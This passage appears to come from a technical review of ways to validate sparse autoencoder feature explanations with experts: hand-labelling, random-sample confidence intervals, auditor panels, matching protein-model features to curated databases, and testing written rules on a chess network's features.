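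The researchers found similar numbers of well-explained features but may have disagreed about which ones they were. The first two researchers' totals add up to less than the full 16,384 features, so their sets could in principle have had no feature in common. Kim and colleagues report Cohen's kappas of 0.48 to 0.66 between pairs of researchers when discussing the 33 features that more than one researcher had labelled by hand. If the kappas come from those features, each is based on only 16 to 25 of them.

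#### Testing the propagated labels

No one knows the correct category for each feature, so Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled them independently, and the author settled the final labels after reading the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues state that these labels reflect the author's interpretation and are not ground truth.

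They compared labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a category with 11 features counts as much as one with 100.

| Labels compared with the reference set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule based only on automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One researcher's hand labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The labels propagated from one researcher | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One researcher's hand and propagated labels together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
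| Two researchers combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three researchers combined | 0.62 |

The propagated labels were much less accurate than the hand labels, and a two-hour session hardly improved on the automatic rule overall, but the mistakes were different. The rule identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and mislabelled 58 percent of them as well explained, while the researchers' sessions identified 67 to 87 percent. The sessions recognised fewer of the well-explained features, but they are a good choice for someone who wants to avoid relying on a meaningless feature.

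Combining the three researchers' labels seems to help a great deal, but testing on the reference set overstates the benefit. At least one of the three labeled each feature in that set by hand, so combining their labels replaces every propagated label in the test. For the other 16,151 features, the combined result still depends entirely on propagated labels.

Those labels may also be more accurate than 0.23 to 0.29 suggests, because the program deliberately sent the researchers many ambiguous features, and easier features could have better labels. One researcher proposed that the program show a random sample of its automatic labels for checking, which would take little extra time and establish whether they are more accurate.

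The order in which the researchers read the material also affected their judgments. Two of them studied the activating examples before the phrases from the explanations. The third read the phrases first and later reversed three judgments, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stick to an initial suggestion. Showing checkers the examples first would take no extra time.

Kim and colleagues call the three reviewers domain experts because all of them had research experience in interpretability. The reviewers could recognise a noisy feature or a missed prefix. The study does not show how quickly or how well a doctor or psychologist would judge explanations from their own field.

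### Checking a random sample

Someone who only needs to know what share of a dictionary's explanations are good can check a random sample. If an expert accepts a share *p* of *n* explanations, the usual 95 percent interval for the whole dictionary is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70 of 100 sampled explanations are good, the estimated share is 70 ± 9 percent, or about 61 to 79 percent. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that range corresponds to about 10,000 to 12,900 good explanations. At two minutes per explanation, the check takes three hours and 20 minutes and costs $233. Halving the margin of error would require checking four times as many features, which would cost about $930.

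The formula breaks down when the expert finds no failures, because the margin becomes zero. If a share *q* of all explanations are bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an expert checks a sample of 100 explanations and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or some 490 bad explanations in this dictionary. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the expert would have to check 3,000 explanations and find no failures, which takes 100 hours.

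These intervals account for sampling error but not for the expert's mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of the explanations are good, and the expert accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. The expert will accept 66 percent on average, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure. Having a second person check part of the sample would give some idea of how large the error is. As with automatic scoring of a sample, anyone who plans to act on a particular feature still has to check that feature.

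#### Why the top-scoring features are no substitute

The calculation works only if every feature has a known chance of selection. Bouchacourt and Brison's sample does not meet this condition, because all 30 features they gave their medical experts came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. Every explanation outside those 60 could have been wrong without changing the result, and checking more of the 60 would not have revealed it.

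The features that people label by hand in DECODE have a different bias, because the program favours ambiguous ones, so they do not support an estimate for the whole dictionary either.

Researchers can still use automatic scores to plan a sample. They can divide the features into bands by score, sample at random within each band, and weight the results by the size of the band. For example, suppose 2,000 features have high scores and 14,384 do not, and the expert checks 50 from each group. If 45 of the high-scoring explanations and 20 of the others are good, the estimate is

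$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.9 + 14{,}384 \times 0.4}{16{,}384} \approx 46\%$$

Simply counting the good explanations in the combined sample would give 65 percent.

### One auditor and a panel for doubtful cases

Checking with several experts takes less of their time if most explanations need only one of them. Zhang and colleagues took this approach for their personality features after finding that their language model accepted about twice as many features as the psychologists did. In the final procedure, the model labels the candidates, one psychologist audits its labels, and a panel of three decides the cases the auditor marks as uncertain.

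If the auditor reads all *N* explanations and marks a share *u* as uncertain, the work comes to *N*(1 + 3*u*) judgments, compared with 3*N* if three people read everything. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many cases were uncertain. With 10 percent uncertain and two minutes per judgment, checking a dictionary of 16,384 features would take 710 hours instead of 1,638. The saving disappears once the auditor marks two thirds of the cases as uncertain.

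The panel never sees the auditor's confident mistakes, which is a serious weakness when the auditor starts from a plausible label such as "cardiogenic shock". The procedure also doesn't measure agreement on the cases that only one person reads. Sending the panel a random selection of those cases, without the auditor's verdict, would address both problems and take a modest amount of extra expert time.

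### Using records that experts have already made

In some subjects, experts have already labelled the data, so researchers can compare features with existing records. The best-developed examples concern protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences, with amino acids as tokens. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Swiss-Prot, the main reference, as a manually curated database in which experts have annotated proteins' structures, functions and important regions.

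*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) compared features from ESM-2, a small protein model, with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. A program marked where each feature was active in 50,000 proteins and looked for the concept whose recorded positions matched best. Simon and Zou used half the proteins to find matches and the other half to confirm them.

Many features are active on only a small part of a region that the database labels as a whole. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision for individual amino acids but recall for whole regions, called domains:

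$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active amino acid}}{\text{all domains of that type}}$$

One feature is active on only two positions in a type of protein domain hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1, but its ordinary recall was only 0.011. Its adjusted recall was 1 because it was active somewhere in all 45 domains tested. The adjustment avoids rejecting a useful match, but the resulting label does not identify the two positions where the feature is active.

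As many as 2,548 of the 10,240 features in a layer matched a concept, meaning that their F1 with it was above 0.5. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual amino acids. Comparing features with expert records therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which ordinary explanation scores have failed to do.

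This kind of check needs almost no expert time once the database records exist. But it can test only concepts that the database contains, and Swiss-Prot records gave labels to fewer than 20 percent of features across the layers. In *RumiFold* (2026), which used a dictionary of 16,384 features for another protein model, only 13.7 percent of the live features had labels, even with more than 9,000 concepts available.

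*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reports higher figures for the same size of ESM-2. In the last layer, 68 percent of features matched labelled positions in a larger database, InterPro, and 94 percent matched the local shape of the protein. However, they counted any match stronger than chance. A feature is typically active on about 1 percent of a protein's amino acids, so a label can match better than chance and still predict the feature poorly. Their percentages are not directly comparable with Simon and Zou's.

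Records are also incomplete, partly because they take so much work to produce. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a database of short protein patterns had only about 350 entries as of 2025. A missing entry makes a correct feature look wrong. For example, one of Simon and Zou's features was strongly active on a protein for which InterPro listed the expected pattern but Swiss-Prot did not. An expert would have to examine such cases one by one to tell whether the database is incomplete or the feature is wrong.

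A label can be imprecise even when a feature matches it. Three features got the same label, a barrel-shaped receptor, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring feature was specific to that receptor. The other two also responded to many other barrel-shaped proteins, so a biologist would have given them a broader name.

Language models can describe features that have no database entry. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents annotated all 16,384 features of one protein dictionary. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe about 1,200 features, and the descriptions predicted how strongly each feature would activate on other proteins with a median correlation of 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (correlation 0.11). Experts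 who checked only the features with database entries would therefore learn little about the quality of the other descriptions.

Labelled data can still show that an explanation fails in new cases. One published feature of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, is described as detecting prophages, which are viral genes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. *LAMBDA*, a test collection of labelled genomes, includes a trial in which this feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The label "prophage" was a reasonable summary of the feature, but it did not reliably predict where the feature would be active in a given genome.

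### Writing rules that a program can check

Experts can also turn an explanation into an exact rule and let a program test it. This suits chess, where a program can work out every legal move, capture and check in a position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It uses methods related to the SAE to break down the computations inside each layer. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so a feature can be active on some squares and inactive on others.

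For each selected feature, the researchers wrote a rule such as "active on the opponent's knights", and a program compared it with up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. Here precision was the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall was the share of squares fitting the rule that were active, so low recall means the rule is too broad. In a detection test, which uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, a rule that is too broad gives low precision instead.

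| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A pawn capturing an opponent's piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square from which the player's queen or rook gives check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Taking a pawn with check, or capturing a queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |

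The rules worked almost perfectly for the location of a piece and less well for tactics. Precision for the six tactical features ranged from 64.5 to 98.3 percent, and four were around 70 percent. Lin and colleagues argue that these figures understate how well they understood the features, because the program counts even fairly weak activity on the wrong square as an error. It ignores only activations below 10 percent of the feature's maximum.

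Low recall is the bigger problem for readers of the explanations. The feature for taking a pawn with check was active on only about one in 13 of the squares that fit its rule, so a reader who used the rule to predict when the feature is active would usually be wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides the tactic among several narrower features. If so, an accurate rule would need conditions that they had not identified.

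Writing rules moves the expert's work to the beginning, because testing a finished rule on a million positions takes no more of the expert's time than testing it on ten. But someone has to understand the feature well enough to write the rule, and the researchers found that language models still struggled to interpret chess features reliably. The researchers list rules for 21 of the roughly 490,000 features in the network's 15 layers. They chose those features because they could interpret them, so the results do not show how many of the others have a meaning that a rule could capture.

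A program also cannot detect that a rule expresses the wrong idea. The paper describes one feature as marking squares that an opponent's rook defends along a row, but the printed rule names a knight, which does not move along rows. The mistake is almost certainly in the table, not the test. A chess player would spot it at once, but a program given that rule would fail or return a meaningless score.

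Rules are less useful in subjects without exact definitions. A program can check whether a patient's lactate was high or whether a drug appears in the record, because the data contain those facts. It can check for "cardiogenic shock" only if someone has already recorded the cause, and a rule for personality traits would itself depend on expert judgment.
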